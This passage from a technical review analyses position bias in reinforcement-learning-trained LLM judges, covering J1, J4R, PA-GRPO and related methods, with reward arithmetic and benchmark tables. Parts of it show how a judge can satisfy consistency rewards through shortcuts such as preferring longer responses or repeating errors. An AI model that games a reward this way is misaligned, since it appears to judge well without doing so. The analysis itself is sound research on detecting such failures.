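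Their reward may also have helped limit position bias. A correct verdict earns proportionally less if its margin is under two points, while a wrong one always loses a full point. Suppose the judge can't tell two responses apart and puts the second ahead by 0.2 points out of habit. It gets +0.1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, an average of −0.45. A tie earns 0, and a guess by two points or more averages 0. A slight preference for one position therefore loses reward even on pairs the judge can't tell apart.

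### Weighting advantages by the batch

The average moved towards 50% without any special correction, but the share of verdicts for the first slot kept varying from batch to batch. To reduce this variance, Jia and colleagues multiplied the advantage of each correct verdict by a weight that depends on how often the judge picked the other slot in the same batch:

$$w_{\text{first}} = \frac{N_{\text{second}}}{N/2}, \qquad w_{\text{second}} = \frac{N_{\text{first}}}{N/2}$$

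Here N is the batch size, and N_first and N_second are the numbers of verdicts for each slot. If the judge picks the first slot in 60% of a batch, a correct verdict for the first slot gets a weight of 0.8 and a correct verdict for the second gets 1.2. Wrong verdicts keep their original advantages.

The weighting visibly reduced the variance between batches. Jia and colleagues show this only in plots, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

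Some of that variance was probably harmless. It was expected to approach zero because the training data are balanced, but this holds only if every batch is balanced too. A perfect judge picks the first slot as often as the better response is there. In a batch of 128 prompts drawn at random, the share of prompts with the better response first has a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points. The weighting treats an uneven batch the same way as a biased judge, so it sometimes reduces the credit for verdicts that were right for good reasons.

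It does add something that the plain reward lacks. Take a judge that cannot read the responses and picks the first slot with probability p on every pair. Under the plain reward, the pushes from a pair's two orders cancel. With the weighting, in very large groups and without division by the standard deviation, the combined push on the log-odds of picking the first slot is proportional to

$$p(1-p)(1-2p)$$

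This is negative above 50% and positive below it, so it moves the judge back towards an even split. It also approaches zero as p approaches 1, so it would do little to correct a judge that already chose the same slot almost every time.

But the correction depends only on the batch total. If the judge always picks the first slot on half the pairs and the second slot on the other half, both weights are 1 and the correction has no effect.

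### Why an average of 50% does not prove order independence

Suppose a judge sees ten pairs, each in both orders, and gives 20 verdicts:

| Pairs | Verdicts in the two orders | Picks of the first slot | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Better response both times | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 5–7 | First slot both times | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 8–10 | Second slot both times | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| All ten | | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

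The judge in the table picks the first slot exactly half the time and is right 70% of the time. A judge that is right in both orders on seven pairs and wrong in both orders on three has the same averages. But on six of the ten pairs, the judge in the table changes its preferred response when the order is swapped, and its consistent accuracy is 40% instead of 70%.

In general, let F be the share of pairs on which a judge picks the first slot both times, and S the share on which it picks the second slot both times. Then

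$$\text{first-slot rate} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{F - S}{2}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = F + S$$

The average preference depends on the difference between F and S, while the flip rate depends on their sum. Accuracy doesn't reveal flips either. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that a judge that flips on a pair is right in one order and wrong in the other, so swapping the responses doesn't necessarily lower its accuracy.

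The published averages for Writing-Zero's judge barely constrain its flip rate. On the team's own test of cultural and creative writing, the judge was right 57.5% of the time. A judge with this accuracy and a first-slot rate of 50% could flip on anywhere from 0% to 85% of the pairs. A majority vote over eight samples raised the accuracy only to 59.2%, so random variation between samples explains few of the judge's errors.

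The training method also did nothing to correct the judge on pairs where it always picked the same slot. Jia and colleagues used dynamic sampling, which discards groups of verdicts with identical rewards. If the judge always picks the second slot for a pair, its verdicts are all correct in one order and all wrong in the other, so the filter discards both groups. Late in training it discarded more than 95% of prompts, which made training so slow that the team stopped early. Most of the discarded prompts may have come from pairs that the judge got right in both orders, but the discard rate alone doesn't show this.

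Cancellation also occurs in judges without this training. In Zhang and colleagues' swap test of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 68 cases favoured the second slot and 38 the first, so most of the order dependence cancelled out in the average.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first response won the majority of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on 17 of 29 questions, which is well within what chance would produce. But separate tests on each question found a significant preference for one position on 24 of the 29. These tests measure position bias only if the responses swapped places between repeated runs. Otherwise, the judge might have preferred one response for its content.

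The effect can be large even in high-stakes decisions. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models decide legal disputes and found that reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Some of these changes came from a consistent preference for one position, and others only showed that the verdicts were unstable.

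But not all flips are random. *Will the Judge Flip?* trained linear classifiers on the activations of four judges as they read a pair in one order, to predict whether the verdict would change in the other order. For all four judges, the classifiers predicted this better than a baseline that didn't use activations.

The average preference is still worth measuring. In *DIAL* (2026), judges' average position effects broadly tracked how often their verdicts changed with the order. An average far from 50% proves that a judge depends on order, because F and S must then differ, but an average near 50% is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

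### J1 and the reward for consistency

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded consistency on individual pairs. They used GRPO to train Llama and Qwen3 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 22,000 synthetic pairs. About 5,000 pairs were responses to maths problems, and the worse response had a wrong final answer. The other 17,000 were responses to ordinary chat requests. For these, a language model altered the request and answered the altered version, so the worse response was a good answer to a different request.

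Both orders of a pair always went into the same batch. For a judge with the same slot preference on every pair, the pushes towards and away from slot A therefore cancel on average within each batch. In batches of randomly ordered pairs, they cancel only over many updates. (J4R and PA-GRPO, which the next section covers, go further and compute advantages across the two orders.)

The arrangement also let Whitehouse and colleagues add a consistency reward to the usual reward of 1 for a correct verdict. The consistency reward is 1 if the judge picks the better response in both orders and 0 if it is wrong in either.

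A judge that cannot read the responses and answers A with probability p is right in both orders with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. The consistency reward therefore pushes the judge towards an even split, and in the simple model this push has the same form as that of Jia and colleagues' weighting, p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). The important difference is that p can now be specific to a single pair. If a judge favours A on some pairs and B on others, the reward corrects both biases, as long as the judge still varies its verdicts on each pair.

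A judge can also earn this reward without judging better. Suppose it always picks the longer response, on pairs where length has nothing to do with quality. It is right in both orders on half of the pairs, while a judge that guesses at random each time is right in both on only a quarter. Yet both judges are right on 50% of their verdicts. When a judge can't tell which response is better, the consistency reward favours any fixed rule based on content, however arbitrary, over guessing. A falling flip rate is therefore good evidence of less position bias but not of better judgement.

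### A judge that sees one response at a time

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained pointwise judges, which give scores from 0 to 10. They had no correct scores to train on, so they used the same pairs. The judge scored the two responses in separate prompts and received a reward of 1 if the better response got the higher score.

Scoring each response separately removes position from the prompt. Giving every response the same score earns no reward, because it produces only ties, and a tie doesn't match the label. However, the judge can't compare the two responses directly, so it gives some pairs equal scores.

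A third version, the multitask judge, was trained on both formats and could use either. The table compares the judges on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of response pairs for questions with checkable answers. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Format | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reversed order | Consistent accuracy | Flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama-70B | Pairwise | 72.9 | 72.3 | 61.2 | 21.9 flips |
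| J1-Llama-70B | Pointwise | – | – | 65.0 | 13.7 ties |
| J1-Qwen-32B | Pairwise | 74.6 | 74.2 | 65.2 | 14.5 flips |
| J1-Qwen-32B | Pointwise | – | – | 69.3 | 13.0 ties |
| J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask | Pairwise | 76.8 | 76.2 | 67.0 | 17.0 flips |
| J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask | Pointwise | – | – | 70.6 | 10.5 ties |

The pairwise judges have almost the same accuracy in both orders, but this is not evidence that they lack a slot preference. The original order was random, so the better response was in each slot about half the time. A judge that always answered A would score about 50% in both orders.

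The flip rates are more informative. After training on both orders, the pairwise judges still changed their preferred response on roughly a seventh to a fifth of pairs when the order was swapped. The table doesn't show which slot the flips favoured, so J1-Llama-70B's flip rate of 21.9% is compatible with picking the first slot anywhere from 39% to 61% of the time. Jia and colleagues published the average preference, which this table lacks, but not the flip rate.

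The flip rates may also be slightly too low. The three accuracy figures for the pairwise J1-Qwen-32B imply that it was right in exactly one order on 18.4% of pairs, but its flip rate is 14.5%. Tied scores or unreadable verdicts in one order would explain the gap if they counted as errors but not as flips.

Part of what remains is probably noise. Whitehouse and colleagues found that averaging scores over more samples raised consistent accuracy and reduced ties in both formats, and averaging would not remove a stable preference for one position.

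J1 concludes that pointwise judges do better on consistent accuracy and pairwise judges do better when each pair appears in one random order. The pairwise advantage depends on how one counts ties. If ties were broken at random, the three pointwise judges would be right on about 72%, 76% and 76% of pairs, compared with 73%, 74% and 77% for their pairwise counterparts. On this benchmark, a developer could remove position from the judge's prompt by having it score each response separately, while losing almost no accuracy.

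### Before and after training

Whitehouse and colleagues report consistent accuracy for the untrained models on two smaller benchmarks. JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, and FollowBenchEval has 205 pairs that test whether responses obey several instructions at once.

| Starting model | JudgeBench, before | JudgeBench, after | FollowBenchEval, before | FollowBenchEval, after |
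|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.3 | 42.0 | 30.2 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.6 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B (multitask) | 70.8 | 71.4 | 70.0 | 77.1 |

Reinforcement learning clearly improved the Llama judges, but Qwen's gain on JudgeBench was only two pairs. Without the accuracy in each order, these figures do not show how much of the improvement came from weaker position bias and how much from better reading.

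EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same data with two rounds of DPO, had lower consistent accuracy than J1 at both Llama sizes. Its 8B version scored 30.2% on JudgeBench, slightly below the untrained model. At least on these data, reinforcement learning did not produce less consistent judges than DPO.

Small differences between runs are weak evidence. In one variant of the 8B judge, Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for wrong verdicts. If this only replaced 0 with −1, it should have changed nothing, because GRPO normalizes the rewards within each group. But consistent accuracy fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval and rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench.

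### Bearing on the strong claim

Both teams removed the skew from their training data, so their results cannot refute the claim that reinforcement learning turns a mild skew into a nearly fixed rule. The Writing-Zero run is some evidence against the broader idea that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever slot preference a judge starts with, because the judge's average preference shrank under GRPO before anyone added a correction for it. But this is a single reported run with an unusual reward and pairs chosen for their large differences in quality, so it is weak evidence about judges whose pairs are mostly close in quality.

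J1's verdicts can still depend on order even though its training data balanced the slots. Balancing removes the reward for preferring one slot overall, but order can still sway a judge when it finds two responses hard to tell apart. J1's consistent accuracy on PPE Correctness is still 61% to 67%, whereas a judge that follows a fixed slot rule would score near zero.

A small change to either recipe would test the strong claim. An experimenter could start with a dataset that has every pair in both orders, choose about 18% of the pairs at random, and delete the copy of each that has the better response in slot B. Slot A would then hold the better response in 55% of the remaining prompts. A run on the full, balanced dataset would serve as the control. The consistency reward would have to be off in both runs, since it needs both orders and discourages the position preference being tested.

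## J4R and PA-GRPO, which compare rollouts across orders

Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders of a pair as unrelated prompts, even when a judge trains on both. If the judge always picks the same slot on a pair, neither order produces an update, as with Writing-Zero's judge. J1's consistency reward doesn't help, since the judge never earns it on such a pair. J4R and PA-GRPO instead compute advantages by comparing rollouts across both orders.

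### Pooling the rollouts

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, call their method equivalent initial state GRPO, because the two prompts differ only in order and pose the same question. For each pair, the algorithm builds both prompts and samples 16 rollouts from each. A rollout earns 1 for the correct verdict, plus 0.5 if it follows the output format or minus 0.5 if it doesn't. The algorithm then computes two advantages for each rollout and adds them:

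$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_{\text{pool}})}{\text{std}(R_{\text{pool}})} + \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_{\text{order}})}{\text{std}(R_{\text{order}})}$$

The first term compares the rollout with all 32 rollouts for the pair, and the second is the ordinary GRPO advantage among the 16 rollouts with the same order. The update changes the probability of a rollout given the prompt that produced it, which matters because the correct letter differs between the two prompts.

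Take four rollouts per order and a judge that answers A in all eight. Leaving out the format reward, which is the same for all of them, the advantages are:

| Prompt | Verdicts | Reward | Ordinary advantage | Pooled advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better response in slot A | A, A, A, A | 1 each | 0 | +1 each |
| Better response in slot B | A, A, A, A | 0 each | 0 | −1 each |

The pool has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so a pair that previously produced no update now produces one. The pushes for and against A cancel out in their effect on any general preference for slot A, but they add up in their effect on how the judge responds to content. This is because one push makes A more likely where A is right, and the other makes A less likely where A is wrong.

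### What pooling changes in the update

On average, ordinary grouping already provides this signal. Let the log-odds of answering A be s + c when the better response is in slot A and s − c when it is in slot B, so that s is the slot preference and c is the preference for the better response. Without the division by the standard deviation, pooling only replaces one baseline with another, and a baseline that does not depend on a rollout's own verdict leaves the average update to s and c unchanged. In this example, however, a rollout's own reward makes up a quarter of the ordinary mean and an eighth of the pooled mean, so the average update keeps 3/4 of its full size under ordinary grouping and 7/8 under pooling, with the same direction.

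The variance changes more. If the judge answers A with probability 95% in both orders, the exact figures for four rollouts per order are:

| | Ordinary | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Average push on c | 0.071 | 0.083 |
| Standard deviation of the push on c | 0.106 | 0.054 |
| Average push on s | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the push on s | 0.106 | 0.053 |

Ordinary grouping gives no update on about 66% of such pairs and a large one on the rest. Pooling spreads the same signal more evenly and halves the noise. But pooling doesn't correct a judge that has nearly stopped answering B, because an advantage of −1 on a verdict with probability p moves that verdict's log-odds in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.05 at p = 0.95 and 0.01 at p = 0.99.

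Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the pooled term relative to the ordinary term, because this judge's pooled standard deviation is about 0.5, compared with about 0.22 within one order. With 16 rollouts per order, the pooled term alone pushes c only about 60% as hard as the ordinary term.

The division can also change the direction of the update when the judge is more certain in one order than in the other. Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time when the better response is in slot A and 50% of the time when it is in slot B. In very large groups, dividing each order by its own standard deviation makes the push towards B about 2.3 times as strong as the push towards A. Dividing both by the pooled standard deviation makes it about 5.3 times as strong, the same ratio as with no division. For this judge, pooling corrects the slot preference faster relative to everything else the judge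 learns.

### J4R's accuracy and consistency

Xu and colleagues trained CompassJudger-7B, an existing open judge, on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to maths and reading questions. The table gives JudgeBench results in percent, with the last two columns calculated from the first two.

| Training | Same choice in both orders | Right in both | Wrong in both | Accuracy averaged over orders |
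|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | 49.1 | 19.7 | 64.7 |
| GRPO, one order per pair, balanced | 73.4 | 52.0 | 21.4 | 65.3 |
| GRPO, both orders as separate prompts | 76.0 | 51.1 | 24.9 | 63.1 |
| Pooled term only | 69.4 | 49.1 | 20.3 | 64.4 |
| Both terms (J4R) | 81.1 | 56.9 | 24.3 | 66.3 |

The third row is the fairest comparison for J4R because it uses the same 16 rollouts per order and the same number of updates. Linking the orders raised consistency by about 5 points and consistent accuracy by nearly 6. With 350 pairs, each score has a standard error of up to 2.7 points. The gains may also come from larger advantages, because on pairs where the judge does equally well in both orders, the two terms are nearly equal and their sum is about twice the ordinary advantage. A run with doubled ordinary advantages would show whether the link itself is responsible.

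The share of pairs on which the choice changed with the order was 12.3 percentage points lower for J4R than for the starting judge. The share judged correctly in both orders rose by about 7.7 points, and the share judged wrongly in both rose by 4.6. Accuracy averaged over orders rose by only 1.6 points, so most of the gain in consistent accuracy came from steadier verdicts. The same holds on ReasoningJudgeBench, a set of 1,483 harder pairs that Xu and colleagues built, where consistency rose from 68.6% to 80.5% and averaged accuracy rose from 53.4% to 54.8%.

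It is harder to explain why the pooled term fails on its own. Xu and colleagues illustrate the failure with two orders of unequal difficulty. In the harder one, 12 rollouts earn 0 and four earn 1. The four good rollouts get an advantage of +1.73 under ordinary grouping but only +0.28 under pooling, because rollouts in the easier order did better still. Xu and colleagues conclude that good rollouts in the hard order get too little reinforcement. But the 12 bad rollouts get −1.23 under pooling, and on average the odds shift according to the gap between the good and bad advantages. Pooling reduces that gap from 2.31 to 1.52, which should slow learning by about a third but not stop it. PA-GRPO, described below, uses the pooled term alone and improves on ordinary GRPO.

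Supervised training did worse than GRPO when both started from the same judge. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on label-balanced judgements written by Llama-3.1-70B, and its consistency on JudgeBench fell to 62.9%. After DPO on similar data, consistency was 68.3%. All the GRPO runs ended above the starting level, though the pooled-only run was above it by just two pairs. The supervised judges imitated another model's reasoning while the GRPO judges learned from their own, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective. It is still evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning is especially prone to increase order dependence when labels are balanced.

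### Harder pairs bring more order dependence

Before training anything, Xu and colleagues compared 11 judges on JudgeBench and three benchmarks that need less reasoning. Consistency fell as the tasks got harder, including in judges that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning. This drop fits the earlier calculation for judges that can barely tell two responses apart.

Xu and colleagues interpret the low consistency as guessing. Coin tosses would give a consistency of 50%. On ReasoningJudgeBench, GPT-4.1-nano was consistent on 50.5% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 48.9%. But a judge that evaluates half of the pairs correctly and always picks slot A on the other half would also have a consistency of 50%.

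### PA-GRPO's permutations and rewards

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to pairwise judging and multiple-choice questions. A pair has only two orders, so PA-GRPO uses both. Four options have 24 orders, of which it uses five: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC and DCBA. The first four are rotations, which put every option in every position once. Rotations also keep neighbouring options in the same sequence, so the method adds the reversed order. Using all 24 orders raised the score on TinyMMLU, a short version of MMLU, from 75% to 77% but took nearly five times as much computation.

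The reversal slightly upsets the balance because each option now appears twice in one position and once in each of the others. If a question's correct answer was originally A, for example, that answer is in last place in two of the five prompts. Across a dataset, these excesses cancel if the correct answers were originally spread evenly across positions, but otherwise they leave a skew.

PA-GRPO computes each advantage over the whole pool, with no separate term for each order. It also adds a consistency reward. For judges, the algorithm matches the first rollout in one order with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on. Both rollouts in a match gain 1 if they choose the same response and lose 1 if they don't. A correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1. Leaving out small terms for length and format, a rollout's total reward is:

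| Verdict | Matched rollout right | Matched rollout wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +2 | 0 |
| Wrong | −2 | 0 |

If the matched rollout is wrong, a right verdict receives no more reward than a wrong one. If consistency had a weight of 2 instead of 1, the right verdict would receive −1 and a second wrong verdict +1, so the judge would get more reward by repeating its error. J1's consistency reward avoids this because it is given only when both verdicts are right.

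Zheng and colleagues tried weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As the weight increased, consistency on MT-Bench, which compares replies in conversations, rose from 86.4% to 88.0% and then 88.6%, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 77.6% and then 76.5%. This trade-off is what we would expect from the rewards, although it is less clear on the other benchmarks.

The choice of training pairs also affects what the judge can learn. Zheng and colleagues kept only pairs on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before judge training, changed its choice when the order changed. This focuses training on order dependence but leaves out every pair that the model got wrong in both orders.

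### How much PA-GRPO adds

The main results compare a model trained with PA-GRPO that writes out its reasoning with an untrained model that answers directly. That makes the improvement look larger than it is, because written reasoning alone makes the untrained model much more consistent. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the same response in both orders.

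| Benchmark | Untrained, direct answer | Untrained, with reasoning | GRPO on both orders | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 25.2 | 68.2 | 80.6 | 88.0 |
| PreferenceBench | 22.6 | 61.3 | 85.1 | 87.2 |
| RewardBench | 31.5 | 76.2 | 76.9 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 34.8 | 48.5 | 56.1 | 58.3 |

On every benchmark except RewardBench, more of the gain over the untrained reasoning model comes from ordinary GRPO, with the two orders as separate examples, than from PA-GRPO's additions. These results are averages over three seeds, so they are better evidence that GRPO on balanced data reduces order dependence than the single Writing-Zero run is.

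On MT-Bench, adding only the consistency reward to GRPO raised consistency from 80.6% to 83.1%, and adding only the pooled advantage raised it to 84.2%. On JudgeBench, the pooled advantage alone lowered consistency slightly, to 55.4%, but raised consistent accuracy from 28.2% to 30.5%. These effects are small, which fits the calculation that pooling mainly reduces noise.

Making verdicts more consistent did not always make them more accurate. On RewardBench, PA-GRPO raised consistency by 5.8 points over GRPO but consistent accuracy by only 0.8. The share of pairs judged wrong in both orders rose from 15.4% to 20.4%. With the larger Qwen3-32B, PA-GRPO's consistent accuracy on JudgeBench was 43.4%, lower than plain GRPO's 45.1%.

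Zheng and colleagues report that the Llama judge reaches 57.1% accuracy on JudgeBench after PA-GRPO, with 58.3% consistency and 32.4% consistent accuracy. The 57.1% figure needs correcting before anyone relies on it, because the other two figures allow an accuracy of at most about 53.3%. Each inconsistent pair can contribute only one right verdict out of two.

### Letter or place

Swapping two responses changes both their places and their letters, so a judge that always picks the first response might prefer either first place or the letter A. Zheng and colleagues tested these preferences separately in the trained Llama judge. The responses exchange only letters in the label-only test and only places in the order-only test. The figures are the percentages of pairs on which the judge chose the same response before and after the exchange.

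| Benchmark | Only labels change | Only order changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 92.2 | 85.1 | 88.0 |
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 82.0 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 79.0 | 45.5 | 58.3 |
| PreferenceBench | 62.8 | 66.9 | 87.2 |

On JudgeBench, the judge's verdicts depend far more on a response's position than on its letter. Consistency is 45.5%, slightly below the 50% expected from coin tosses, even though the training was meant to remove this dependence on position. However, the order-only test labels the first response B, a format the judge never saw in training. If the judge prefers the first response but writes "A" because the first response had that label in training, the evaluator records a vote for the second.

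Unfamiliar prompts may also explain the PreferenceBench result, where the judge is much more consistent when letter and place change together, as they did in training. The judge may have learned to handle that one kind of swap without learning to ignore letters and places in general. Zheng and colleagues report this breakdown only after PA-GRPO, so we can't tell from it whether training reduced the letter preference or the place preference more.

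A skewed dataset has the same ambiguity, since it rewards choosing the letter A and choosing the first position equally. An experimenter who trains a judge on a 55/45 split could use these two tests to tell which one the judge learned. If it learned the letter, it might lose its bias when the prompt calls the responses "1" and "2", but it would keep the bias if it learned the position.

### Reordered copies in supervised training

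A simpler remedy is to fine-tune on reordered copies of each example. In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on tasks other than judging, in which models answer questions after reading several documents or worked examples whose order should not matter. They fine-tuned three small language models on 2,000 examples from each of five datasets, then repeated the training with eight orders of every example.

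The reordered copies raised consistency in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, but lowered accuracy in 14. On CM17K, a set of maths problems, Llama-3.2-3B's consistency rose from 70.5% to 77.1% while its accuracy fell from 15.1% to 10.0%. It became more consistent mostly by repeating the same mistakes, as the share of orders that produced its most common wrong answer rose from 56.8% to 68.0%.

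The reordering may not have caused the lower accuracy, because the second run also trained on eight times as many examples from the same 2,000 questions. Repeating each example eight times in one order would be the right control.

Chu and colleagues propose a reinforcement learning method, dual group advantage optimization (DGAO), to improve accuracy and stability together. It samples one answer for each of the eight orders and rewards it with 1 or 0. The advantage has one part for the question as a whole and one for the individual answer:

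$$A = \alpha\,(\bar{R}_{\text{question}} - \bar{R}_{\text{batch}}) + (1-\alpha)\,(R - \bar{R}_{\text{question}})$$

The first part is meant to reward stability. But α is 0.5 in the experiments, so the question's average cancels, leaving ½(R − R̄_batch). At that setting, DGAO compares each answer with the batch average and does not treat stability as a separate goal.

After a supervised phase on half of the reordered data, DGAO was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning in all 15 combinations and more consistent in 14, though many of the gains were below one point. GRPO, tested with one model on two datasets, slightly lowered consistency on both. The difference may come from the baseline, because comparison with the batch still produces an update when every answer to a question earns the same reward. The DGAO results therefore support training on reordered prompts with reinforcement learning,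 but provide little evidence about whether linking the orders helps.

### Costs, and shortcuts that survive a swap

J4R needs no more rollouts per pair than GRPO with groups of 32, but it splits them between two prompts. With 16 rollouts in total, it scored 40.9% on ReasoningJudgeBench, about the same as ordinary GRPO's 41.3% with 32. J4R scored 45.0% with 32 rollouts and did not improve with 64. PA-GRPO samples eight rollouts per order, or 16 for a pair and 40 for a four-option question. A judge that ranks five responses at once would have 120 orders to choose from.

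Swapping also doesn't remove spurious correlations with features of the response itself, such as length. If the longer response is better in 55% of the training pairs, it is still better in 55% of the prompts when every pair appears in both orders. A judge that can't assess quality but can detect length then has the same incentive to always choose the longer response as it would have to always choose slot A if the better response were there in 55% of the prompts.

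Pooling cannot correct this judge either. When the longer response is worse, the judge picks it in both orders, so all its rollouts earn 0 and both the ordinary and pooled advantages are zero. Pooling helps with a slot preference because the rewards then differ between orders, which doesn't happen with a length preference. This judge would score 100% consistency on a swap test.

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, two responses discuss why a healthy man might visit a hospital every day and why the question is interesting. The judge trained with ordinary GRPO chose whichever response was labelled A, while the PA-GRPO judge chose the same response in both orders. Part of the PA-GRPO judge's stated reasoning was that this response made six points about the question's interest and the other made five. The six-point response may well be better, but consistency across orders does not show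 whether the judge responded to quality or to the count.

To guard against a judge relying on length as well as position, developers have to balance the pairs themselves so that the longer response is better half the time, or match the two responses closely in length. For each question in ReasoningJudgeBench, Xu and colleagues paired the right and wrong answers that were closest in length.
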